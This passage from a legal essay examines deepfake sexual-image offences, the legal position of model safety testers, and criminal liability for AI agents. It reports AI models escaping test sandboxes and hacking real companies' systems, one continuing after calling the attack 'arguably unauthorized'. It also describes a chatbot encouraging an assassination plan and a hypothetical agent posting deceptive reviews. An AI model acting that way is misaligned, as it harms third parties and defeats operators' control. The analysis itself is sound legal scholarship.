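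Japanese cases doubled in the meantime, which slightly favours the police's explanation, but the Japanese figures cover only children and start from a low base. Another Korean series is evidence against that explanation. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that 3,052 victims aged 19 or under sought help over digital sex crimes in 2025, the first total above 3,000 since counting began in 2018. But that series includes hidden cameras and online grooming, and it also rises when more victims learn that help exists.

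None of these counts isolates the effect of dropping a fault element. That would require surveying comparable groups of teenagers about what they had done, before and after the change, in a country that changed its law and in one that didn't. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. If that holds in Korea, its investigators may have deterred more people than its legislators did. But foreign platforms answered only 58% of the 26,697 data requests that Korean police sent them, a problem that no change to the fault element would solve.

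The law can also miss people it was meant to cover. Herald Business reported that a court in Cheonan acquitted a man in his twenties of possessing child sexual exploitation material. He had paid 20,000 won (about $13) for pictures that put the faces of under-age celebrities on women's naked bodies.

### Testing a model for abuse images

Safety testers are the clearest example of people whom the possession and making offences catch by accident. A developer who wants to know whether an image model will produce child abuse images has to prompt it for them. If the model produces any, the tester has committed a serious crime.

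The English offences give little protection to people who test whether a model will produce child abuse images. The legitimate-reason defence covers possessing an abuse image but not making one, and prompting a model to produce an image amounts to making it. The 1978 Act does excuse people who prove that they had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that testing prevents crime, but relying on that argument would be rash, because an employee could go to prison if the court disagreed.

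In November 2025 the British government tabled an amendment to what became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It would let ministers authorise designated bodies, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, to examine models and check their safeguards, according to *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* in Today's Family Lawyer. The government said that criminal liability was stopping developers from testing, so people could remove images only after someone had made and shared them. The proposal would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

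Testing for intimate images is easier when they depict adults, because a tester can upload a photograph of a willing colleague. Nobody can give that consent for a child, so the scheme matters most when testing for images of children.

If the law punished only people who made such images for a bad purpose, honest testers would be safe without asking anyone, but any offender could claim to be a tester. The British scheme has the advantage of requiring permission in advance, so testers' honesty can be considered before anyone makes an image. But protection then depends on a minister's list, which a company with a compliance department can get on more easily than a doctoral student or a volunteer who maintains an open-weight model. Such students and volunteers are often the people who find the faults.

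American testers are in a worse position when the images show children, but a better one when they show adults. As of 2025, neither of the federal sections on abuse images made an exception for testing. The requirement that a person act "knowingly" doesn't protect testers, because they know what they are asking for. The defence that nobody used a real child may also fail if the model's training data included photographs of real children. Federal law protects companies that report abuse images and preserve copies for the police, but only if they find the images on their services rather than create them. Testing with images of adults is mostly not a problem, since the TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes publishing a fake, not making one.

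A cautious American developer can test indirectly by checking separately whether a model produces nude adults and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children, then inferring that a model capable of both could combine them. This helps the developer decide what to remove from the training data. It is a poor test of a filter meant to block the combination, because only the forbidden prompt shows whether the filter works.

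The gap matters more now that the EU ban makes providers answerable for inadequate safeguards, because a provider can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate if testing them is a crime.

### Six people and five designs

The table applies five designs to sexual fakes of a recognisable adult. The consent design covers making and sharing, as in England. The possession designs have no exceptions, but under the reverse burden the accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know what the file was or had a legitimate reason for having it. The tool design covers making, adapting and supplying a generator.

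| Person | Purpose to harm | No reasonable belief in consent | Knowing possession | Possession with a reverse burden | Tool offence with a reasonable-steps defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager making a joke | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Recipient who never opened the file | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty if unaware of the file | Guilty unless he proves ignorance | Not guilty |
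| Safety tester | Not guilty | Guilty unless the person shown agreed | Guilty if she keeps the results | Guilty unless she proves a legitimate reason | Not guilty unless she strips out a filter |
| Victim keeping evidence | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless she proves a legitimate reason | Not guilty |
| Developer of a general model | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty unless it knowingly stores such output | The same, but it may have to prove ignorance | Guilty if the model looks like a nude generator and a reasonable precaution is missing |
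| Determined abuser | Guilty if prosecutors prove the motive | Guilty | Guilty if police find the files | Guilty if police find the files | Not guilty if he uses someone else's tool |

Nobody in the table is wrongly convicted under the purpose design. Its weakness is that the abuser in the last row, who makes hundreds of fakes of women he knows purely for his own gratification, can escape conviction. If he does not want the women to find out, he has no purpose to harm them, so he is not guilty.

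An offence based on lack of consent covers him. The only person it wrongly catches is the tester, who can avoid the problem by finding a volunteer. The teenager is a harder case. He did something wrong by using a real person's face for a sexual joke without asking her, so convicting him of something is not obviously unjust. The objection is that he would get the same conviction as the abuser, and a legislature can fix that by dividing the offence into degrees of seriousness.

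Punishing knowing possession has the strangest result, because it criminalises a victim who saves the picture to show the police, a friend who takes a screenshot for her, and people who monitor the channels. ReSET, a South Korean monitoring group, told the Associated Press in 2024 that a random search of one chat room had found more than 4,000 sexually exploitative items. Viewing sexual deepfakes is now an offence in South Korea, so monitors would have to rely on the *Criminal Act*'s general excuse for acts that do not violate social norms and, in practice, on prosecutors' good sense.

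A reverse burden of proof can also punish recipients who never looked. Suppose that someone posts a fake in a chat of 40 pupils and every phone saves it automatically. Twenty-five pupils open it and keep it, and fifteen never look. Phone records show that 20 of the first group looked and that 12 of the second did not. The other eight have only their word, which a court has no reason to believe or disbelieve. If the prosecution has to prove knowledge, all eight go free, including five who looked. If the pupils have to prove ignorance, the court convicts all eight, including three who never looked. The burden of proof matters only in unresolved cases like these, so better phone records would reduce wrong verdicts under either rule.

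The tool offence wrongly catches fewer private individuals than any other design except the purpose design, because most people never supply a generator. The person at risk of being wrongly caught is the developer who overlooked a precaution that seems obvious afterwards. The offence also misses the abuser who downloads an app that someone else built. A legislature that wants to reach both the abuser and the app's owner therefore needs a consent offence alongside the tool offence, as England now has.

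### Can discretion contain the excess?

Supporters of the broader offences reply that the narrower ones left victims without recourse. The Associated Press interviewed a 30-year-old South Korean woman who was sent fake nudes of herself in 2021, along with videos and abusive messages. A screenshot showed one of the crude images in a chat room with 42 people. Three years later she was still being treated for panic disorder and post-traumatic stress. Police detained five men, including two who had attended her university, but she recalled no meaningful contact with either of the two.

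Observers told the news agency that teenage boys in South Korea do this as a prank, out of curiosity or out of misogyny. A victim usually cannot tell which, and knowing would make little difference to her. This is a good reason not to make guilt depend on a wish to hurt, but a weaker reason to punish people who never opened the file, since they added nothing to what happened to her.

Officials can also deal with minor cases mildly. In England, police can record a crime and note that taking it further would not be in the public interest, as they commonly do when teenagers share sexual pictures of themselves. Prosecutions over indecent images of children need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, although any Crown Prosecutor can give it. South Korean prosecutors can suspend an indictment, so the suspect never stands trial.

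Diversion of this kind can go wrong. In September 2026 police arrested an officer from Seoul's Dongdaemun station who is accused of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew. They found about 5,600 illicit files, including 1,600 items of child sexual abuse material, according to Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*. Yonhap reported that, before he joined the force, prosecutors had suspended an indictment against him for a similar offence. One case does not show how often diversion fails, and few people would hear about the many cases in which it works. But it does show that prosecutors cannot always tell from a first offence whether a young man was being foolish or is determined to keep offending.

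Husak goes further and objects to the need for discretion itself. If the victim with her screenshot is safe only because no sensible prosecutor would charge her, she has no defence against an unreasonable prosecutor or an abuser who threatens to report her. Prosecution guidance can also change without a vote.

Legislators can avoid much of this by writing the limits into the statute. English law already limits one consequence of conviction in this way, since a person under 18 convicted of making or possessing indecent images goes on the sex offenders register only if the sentence is at least 12 months. A possession offence could likewise exclude the person shown in the picture, anyone keeping it to report a crime, and anyone who deletes it promptly. The statute could require the accused only to point to some evidence that an exception applies, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.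 These exceptions would protect people whom the present laws leave to a prosecutor's judgment, without helping the Seoul officer.

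## Who is guilty when an AI agent does what nobody asked?

An AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. Someone who tells an agent to commit a crime poses no new problem, because the instruction shows what he wanted. The hard cases are those in which an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no person chose it. For example, Femi's agent saved a picture he never wanted. In 2026, four American companies reported agents that had done much worse.

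### The 2026 intrusions

All four companies were testing how well their models could hack, partly to decide what safeguards the models needed. In such a test, the model typically has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

The most serious case was at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got out of an isolated test environment and, from 10 July, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's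 monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part two days later. According to an earlier OpenAI notice (2026), the models also used other people's accounts on four services.

That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that models in six runs had entered the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. In the worst case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model took credentials from a security company and used them to go further into its systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access,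 but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test run by Irregular, which said the cause was the same fault Anthropic had described, as Gold reported for CNN. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests. Google had known since late July and said nothing until journalists asked, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Google explained that the models had done no damage and had stopped when they found that the systems were real. The models reportedly took no information either (Kerns 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

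No report suggests that anyone at these companies chose the targets. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But it had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. In early July agents caused an outage, and security staff opened an incident. Testing resumed once the staff had fixed what they found, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within days. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May.

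### The American hacking statute, element by element

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. Its broadest offence covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information by doing so. Most of those elements are easy to find in the Hugging Face case.

The accused must be a person. Under the Act, that includes a company but not software, so the defendant would be OpenAI or someone who works there. A court would probably treat the agents' access as OpenAI's, since someone who runs a program that logs into a stranger's account has accessed that account. Hugging Face had not authorized the access, and the agents obtained information.

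Intention is missing. Johnson (2026) notes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew at the time why the access was unauthorized. OpenAI connected its tests to the break-in on 20 July, after it had ended.

Other parts of the Act punish damage. One applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. It covers a person who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and recklessly crashes it, but not a company that recklessly lets an agent break in and crash it, because the access itself must be intentional. Another offence requires no fault about the damage, but it also requires intentional access. The Act defines damage as impairing data or systems, so an agent that only copies a file may not cause any.

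Anthropic, Meta and Google wanted their models to hack a practice target. Under the criminal law doctrine of transferred malice, someone who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. The doctrine does not apply here, because the companies had permission to attack the practice target and so had no guilty intention to transfer.

This statute, which critics called too broad for decades, is too narrow for agents, and English law has the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the accused must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 3 accepts recklessness about impairing a computer, but the accused must still know that the act causing the impairment is unauthorised.

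### Can the company answer for the agent's state of mind?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents, the result "would read like a criminal indictment", complete with a confession.

His comparison has force because American federal law makes a company guilty of crimes its employees commit in their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, even if it told them not to. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director was guilty. Some of OpenAI's agents also wrote down what they were doing. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, and the same words in an employee's email would be damaging evidence against that employee.

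The substitution does not make everyone guilty, though. An employee whose boss had assured him that every system he could reach was part of a simulation would have made an honest mistake about the facts. Most of what Anthropic's models did fits that description. The exceptions are four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, noted that the system was real and continued, although in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped when the evidence showed that its target was real, and Google says its models did too.

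Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks this kind of argument would fail against the companies. He told the Associated Press that whatever an agent may intend will be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The rule on employees attributes a human employee's guilty mind to the company, and courts do not recognise a guilty mind in software, though some scholars would. Raj is probably right about present law, and Ohm does not really disagree. Ohm told the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for people, could limit what hacking law can do. His comparison is better read as a reason to change the statute than as a prediction that a company would be convicted.

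Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI and cybersecurity, bases the companies' guilt on what they have learned since. He told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its models might do this, and that nobody can after a second, third or fourth case. But the timing limits his argument, because Google's intrusions happened in May and OpenAI's in July, before the public knew of any, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The warning signs OpenAI itself had are better evidence against OpenAI than anything other companies disclosed later.

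The argument is stronger for future tests, but it is hard to say exactly what a company knows. Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500. If a company repeated that many runs with the same faults, it could expect six more, and if the runs were independent, the chance of none would be about one in 400. Four of the six came from one scenario, so the runs were not quite independent and the chance of none is somewhat higher. The company would therefore be practically certain that some run would go wrong, while believing that any particular run almost certainly would not. Courts don't usually treat that as knowledge. A builder of a hundred towers can be nearly sure that somebody will die on one of the sites, but nobody calls those deaths knowing killings if the builder took proper care. A builder who took no care would usually be called reckless, and recklessness about access is not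 enough under the hacking statute.

Charges also depend on whether prosecutors want to bring them. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish people who lawfully created something that a criminal later altered. None of the four companies would meet the first description. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not use the current hacking statute. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a firm that tested recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Hugging Face was the victim, and its chief executive said he saw "no malicious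 intent" on OpenAI's part.

A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) takes a harder line, calling it unacceptable to blame "misconfigurations" when so much is at stake. This complaint is about a lack of care, so it is clearly relevant to a law on negligence but barely relevant to a law on intentional access.

### Five scenarios and twenty outcomes

Companies that test their own agents are an unusual case because they are both developer and user. Most agents will work for someone other than their developer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) works through five scenarios in which an agent organises a crime and hires people online to do the physical parts. Agents can already hire people through websites such as RentAHuman, where one advertised in February 2026 for somebody to meet its user in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

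In the central scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and comes back weeks later to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme with hired staff and meetings. For each scenario, Krook asks whether the user, the developer, the hired people and the agent would each be liable. The agent is never liable, so the table leaves it out.

| Scenario | User | Developer | People the agent hires |
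|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a lawful task commits a crime | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if they knew |
| User gets round the safeguards to commit a crime | Liable | Possibly, for negligence | Liable if they knew or chose not to ask |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Liable if they knew |
| Several users share the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Liable if they knew or chose not to ask |
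| Agents give orders to other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Liable if they knew |

Krook counts twenty outcomes when the agent is included. Someone is clearly liable in one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. Krook concludes that the law needs reform.

The count of nine "not liable" outcomes makes the gap look wider than it is, because five are for the agent itself. Krook also rejects punishing agents, since a user could open a new account and start again. Of the fifteen outcomes for people and companies, only four are "not liable". Another ten depend on what someone knew, which is how criminal law is supposed to work. The top row is better evidence for a gap. If the pyramid scheme needed no hired staff, as in the 2026 intrusions, nobody would be guilty.

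### Reaching a human through the agent

Krook retells a sixteenth-century English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not, because she did not know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the person who uses an innocent agent commits the crime himself. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" someone else to do what would be an offence.

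The innocent agency rule works well for a criminal who uses an AI agent, though a court may not need it, since the agent could simply count as his tool. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude against about thirty targets. Claude did most of the work, but nobody would doubt the hackers' guilt for that reason. But innocent agency requires a guilty person at the start of the chain of events, and the user who wanted to be rich is not one.

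Its main effect in Krook's scenarios is to protect the people hired. Suppose a terrorist's AI agent hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, a third to rent storage and a fourth to buy tickets for a big match. Each errand is lawful, and someone who knows of only one has no guilty mind. A person who strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may still count as knowing it.

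A person can also be guilty of helping or encouraging somebody else's crime. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his AI companion on the Replika app that he was an assassin. It replied "I'm impressed", and later encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Police arrested him in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. English law requires very little encouragement. In *R v Giannetto* (1997) the judges thought it would be enough to say "oh goody" to a man who announces that he is going to kill his wife. A human friend who typed the chatbot's replies, and meant them, would have risked a long sentence. But a helper has to intend to help, and nobody at the company that made the app had heard of Chail's plan.

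Krook's account makes users liable slightly more often than English law does. Relying on a case from 1985, Krook treats a user who starts a small crime as responsible for a more serious one of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee*, and foresight is now only evidence of intention. Suppose Hana tells an agent to copy a rival's customer list, knowing that it might wreck the server, and it does. Her foresight alone doesn't establish that she intended the damage. She would still be liable under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act, because she knew the access was unauthorised and was reckless about the damage.

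Since the Serious Crime Act 2007, it has been an offence to assist a crime, intending or believing that somebody will commit it, even if nobody does. Krook says that people who help with a planned crime are mostly immune if it never happens, but this is out of date because it relies on a Law Commission report from 2006.

### Recklessness and the company's own fault

Some crimes do not require intent. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, an English prosecutor could charge a company or an engineer with gross negligence manslaughter, and many American states punish reckless killing. The charge would rest on the accused's own act of running or releasing the agent, so the prosecutor would not have to attribute the agent's choices to a human. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the risk of death was obvious enough and that running or releasing the agent caused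 the deaths. No similar offence covers an intrusion that only exposes data.

A further obstacle, according to Krook, is that the common law rarely punishes a failure to act. The main exception Krook gives is *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), in which a car's owner sat beside a driver who was going dangerously fast and did not stop her. Krook says a developer is not in that position when a stranger prompts its model. That seems right for a released product. A company running its own test is much closer to the owner's position, since it can end the test at any moment. But the owner in 1907 could see how fast the car was going. Anthropic concedes that it would have found the problem sooner if it had watched its tests as they ran, and a company that should have been watching but wasn't is negligent at most.

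A company may be at fault as a whole even if no single employee was. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew. At OpenAI, one team had seen in May that an agent could reach the internet, and the people who ran the tests in July knew that the models would be trying to hack. Taken together, these facts mean the company knew its agents might hack something outside. That is good evidence of recklessness, but combining what employees knew does not create an intention that none of them had.

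The English rule on companies doesn't help prosecutors either, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes a company liable only if a senior manager commits the crime. Australia's federal criminal code goes further by letting prosecutors prove a company's intention from a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. This could matter in practice, because Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the September hearing, listed Australian government systems among the recent targets of AI agents. But the code requires an employee, officer or agent of the company to have committed the act, and it is doubtful whether "agent" there can mean software.

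Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and does not lock the cage. English law has a similar crime for dogs. Under section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991, an owner is guilty if the dog is dangerously out of control, whether or not he had any reason to expect it. The Court of Appeal limited the offence in 2013, holding that something the owner did or failed to do must have contributed. It quashed the conviction of a man whose dog attacked police officers after they broke down his door. A similar offence for agents would easily cover all four companies. It would also cover the shop owner whose agent, told to bring in more customers, posted a fake nude of a celebrity. Krook, who proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, would accept much of this. The objection, which Lord Reid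 made on behalf of landlords in *Sweet v Parsley*, is that ordinary people cannot protect themselves from such a law by being careful.

Offences of failing to prevent a crime avoid that objection. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Parliament applied the same pattern to tax evasion in 2017 and, for large organisations, to fraud from September 2025. A company can be guilty even if no manager knew of the crime. These laws do not cover AI agents, because a person must have committed the underlying crime, including its fault element. A legislature could change that by making a company liable when its agent does what would be a crime if a person did it knowingly, unless the company had taken reasonable precautions. That would in effect write Ohm's substitution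 into the statute, and courts would have to decide from an agent's logs what a person who had written them would have known.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced an AI Agent Accountability Act. Accounts conflict on whether they had already introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had, while LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to.

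*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest description of the bill. The bill would amend the hacking statute to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable. A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking. The US and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

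The reports differ on details that determine how much the bill would change the law. In 葉's version, an operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause damage, which is hardly easier to prove than what present law requires. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes liability for users' "reckless deployment" and companies' "reckless design". If that is the test, prosecutors need to show only that the operator saw a serious risk and ignored it. For developers, "should have known" is a negligence standard, and "reckless" is more demanding.

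For the leading companies the difference may not matter much, since they measure their models' hacking ability and know that they can hack. The open question would be whether the safeguards were reasonable, and the 2026 cases would be close. OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse, because the test would otherwise be useless, and relied on isolation instead. Anthropic wrote that checking all internet connections beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. A jury might see that statement as proof of negligence or as hindsight. Irregular would be in a difficult position too, since it ran the environment in three of the four companies' cases and might count as an operator.

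Most Republicans on the subcommittee were wary of new rules for a different reason. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China, which is also President Trump's position. At the end of September Trump had AI executives sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding". The need to keep up with China is an argument against regulating AI companies generally, and it is weakest against this bill, which asks for reasonable safeguards against breaking into other people's computers.

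Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, because laws like the hacking statute are supposed to treat all technologies alike. Congress could answer this objection by punishing anyone who recklessly causes a program to enter a computer without authorization. But that offence would also cover people who write ordinary software that collects data from websites, and it would revive the old complaint that the statute is too broad. An offence limited to AI agents would be cruder but would do less harm.

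A more serious objection is that making carelessness a crime could discourage disclosure. Ohm told the senators that no law requires AI companies to report such incidents. Almost everything the public knows about the 2026 intrusions comes from the companies, and Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking. If carelessness were a crime, each of those reports would be evidence for the prosecution, and a company's lawyers might advise it not to look. Google kept quiet for about seven weeks even without that threat of prosecution. The bill would work better if it required companies to report incidents and gave some credit to those that do.

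The bill would probably be hardest on developers of open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that the models help defenders.

Ohm would put more weight on civil law. He suggested letting victims sue under the hacking statute and holding developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious injury. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). California already bars civil defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own.

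### The GUARD Act

Another of Hawley's bills, which concerns chatbots that draw minors into sexual conversations or urge them to hurt themselves or others, is further along. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Office of Senator Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026) and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May.

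The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) avoids the problem of the agent's intent by punishing the company for making a chatbot publicly available. The chatbot's conduct toward minors is a circumstance of the crime, which the company must know of or recklessly disregard. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to attribute that conduct to anyone. The hacking statute could be rewritten in the same way.

The committee changed the offence considerably.

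| | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's act | Designing, developing or making available | Making publicly available |
| Sexual content: what the company must know or disregard | That the chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | That it engages minors in such conduct or gives them such material |
| Violence and self-harm | Encouraging or promoting it, to users of any age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors, now including homicide |
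| Maximum fine | $100,000 per offence | $250,000 per offence |

The original wording on sexual content would have covered almost every developer, because any chatbot that talks freely poses some risk of saying something sexual to a fifteen-year-old, and every developer knows it. Under the new wording, the chatbot must actually do so, and the company must know or ignore a serious chance that it does. A company that learns of a fault and repairs it quickly has a good defense. The drawback is that the provision on violence no longer covers adults. Chail was nineteen when he spoke to his chatbot, so the bill's original text might have applied to the company, but the present text would not.

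The Supreme Court also required recklessness for threats in *Counterman*, so the fault element is probably the part of the bill safest from a free speech challenge. Other parts are more open to challenge. "Solicits" normally describes someone who wants a thing done, so a court would have to decide what it means for software, presumably by looking at the words the chatbot used. The bill also does not say whether each chatbot or each conversation counts as an offence. A $250,000 fine would be trivial for a large company if applied per chatbot, but potentially ruinous if applied per conversation.

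The bill would also bar minors from AI companions and freeze every existing companion account until the user proves he is an adult, for example with an identity document or a bank record. That burden would fall mostly on adults, and it would tie people's names to some of their most private conversations. But the age checks would make recklessness easier to judge, since a company that had checked its users' ages could no longer claim it didn't know children were using its service.

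## Can an AI system itself have intent in the legal sense?

No court has convicted software, but what an agent meant to do can still decide whether a person or company is guilty. If legislators extended failure-to-prevent offences to AI agents, courts would have to decide what an agent knew. Some offences also depend almost entirely on intention. Spoofing, for example, means placing orders on a financial market with the aim of cancelling them before anyone accepts. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so without that aim there is no offence. If software cannot have aims, a trader whose software learned to spoof by itself has a ready defence.

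Ashton (2021) says in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that a good definition of intent would make it harder for owners to claim they did not know what their software was doing.

### What did the kettle seller's agent intend?

Isaac sells kettles online and tells an AI agent to raise sales. The agent could post false customer reviews claiming that the kettle switches itself off when it boils dry, which it doesn't. It could also rewrite the product page honestly, or do nothing. It expects 50 extra sales from the reviews and 20 from the rewrite, and it scores one point per extra sale. The agent is practically certain that the reviews would take customers from a rival seller, and it estimates a 2% chance that a buyer who trusts them will start a fire. It posts the reviews.

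Computer scientists have proposed several definitions of what such an agent intends. Ashton's comes from English criminal law. An agent directly intends a result x by taking an action a if:

- it could have taken some other action, a′;
- it can observe or infer x;
- by its own estimate, a can cause x, so P(x | a) > 0; and
- either it aims at x, or some alternative was less likely to cause x, so P(x | a′) < P(x | a).

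An agent also directly intends whatever it must bring about to achieve an intended result. Isaac's agent aims for extra sales, and the shoppers' false belief is its means of getting them.

The last condition is too broad. Ashton calls its second half "implicit aim" and defends it by pointing to what courts do, since a man who fires a loaded gun at someone's head can hardly deny that he aimed to hurt them. But driving to the shops makes a crash more likely than staying at home, so on a literal reading every driver directly intends to crash. Isaac's agent would likewise directly intend the fire, because the honest rewrite carried less risk of one. Criminal lawyers would call that recklessness at most. The definition works better if it drops implicit aim or treats it only as evidence of intent.

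Under Ashton's definition, an agent obliquely intends a result x of its act a if it intends some other result y through a and thinks x almost certain either once it acts, P(x | a) ≈ 1, or once it succeeds, P(x | a, y) ≈ 1. His example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. If the bomb has a 10% chance of exploding, the passengers' deaths are far from certain when he plants it, and he would be acquitted of murder under a literal reading of *Woollin* if it went off. Ashton's definition counts the deaths as intended because they are certain if the plan works. The Law Commission proposed much the same rule in 1993.

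Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, starts from choice instead of law. Roughly, someone intends a result if they would not have bothered to act had the result been settled anyway. Write EU for the agent's expected score. The agent intends to affect an outcome O by doing a if, for some alternative a′,

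EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O held at the value that a would give it),

and no smaller set of outcomes passes the same test. (O may also count as part of a larger set, for agents with several reasons.) If the 50 extra sales were guaranteed, the agent would do just as well by doing nothing, so it intends the sales. If shoppers already believed the false claim, an honest rewrite would do at least as well as the reviews, so it intends the deception. If the rival's loss were guaranteed, the reviews would still score 50 and the rewrite 20, so it does not intend the loss.

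Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition. They compare whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in each situation, and hold an outcome fixed only in the situations where the agent's choice made a difference. In symbols, an agent following policy π intentionally causes O if, for some other policy π̂,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O fixed as π would leave it in situations W],

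where U is the agent's score and neither O nor W contains anything superfluous.

The difference matters when luck is involved. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a television chef recommends the kettle, in which case Isaac sells 200 extra whatever the agent does. Under Halpern's definition, an agent intends to bring about the best outcome it thinks possible. Here that is the 200 sales it cannot influence, not the 50 it can. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the 50 and has no intention about the 200, which is surely right.

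| Result of the reviews | Agent's estimate | Ashton | Halpern | Ward and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra sales | 50 | Direct intent | Intends to affect them | Intended |
| Shoppers believe the false claim | Practically certain | Direct intent, as a means | Intended | Intended |
| Rival loses customers | Practically certain | Oblique intent | Not intended | Not intended |
| A buyer's kitchen burns | 2% | Not intended, unless implicit aim counts | Not intended | Not intended |

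All three definitions give the same result for the deception, which matters most for a fraud charge. England's Fraud Act 2006 requires an intention to make a gain or cause a loss, and the gain is in the first row. The Act also requires dishonesty, which none of the definitions covers. The definitions' results differ for the rival. If an offence accepted oblique intent to ruin a competitor, only Ashton's definition would match a court's decision about a person.

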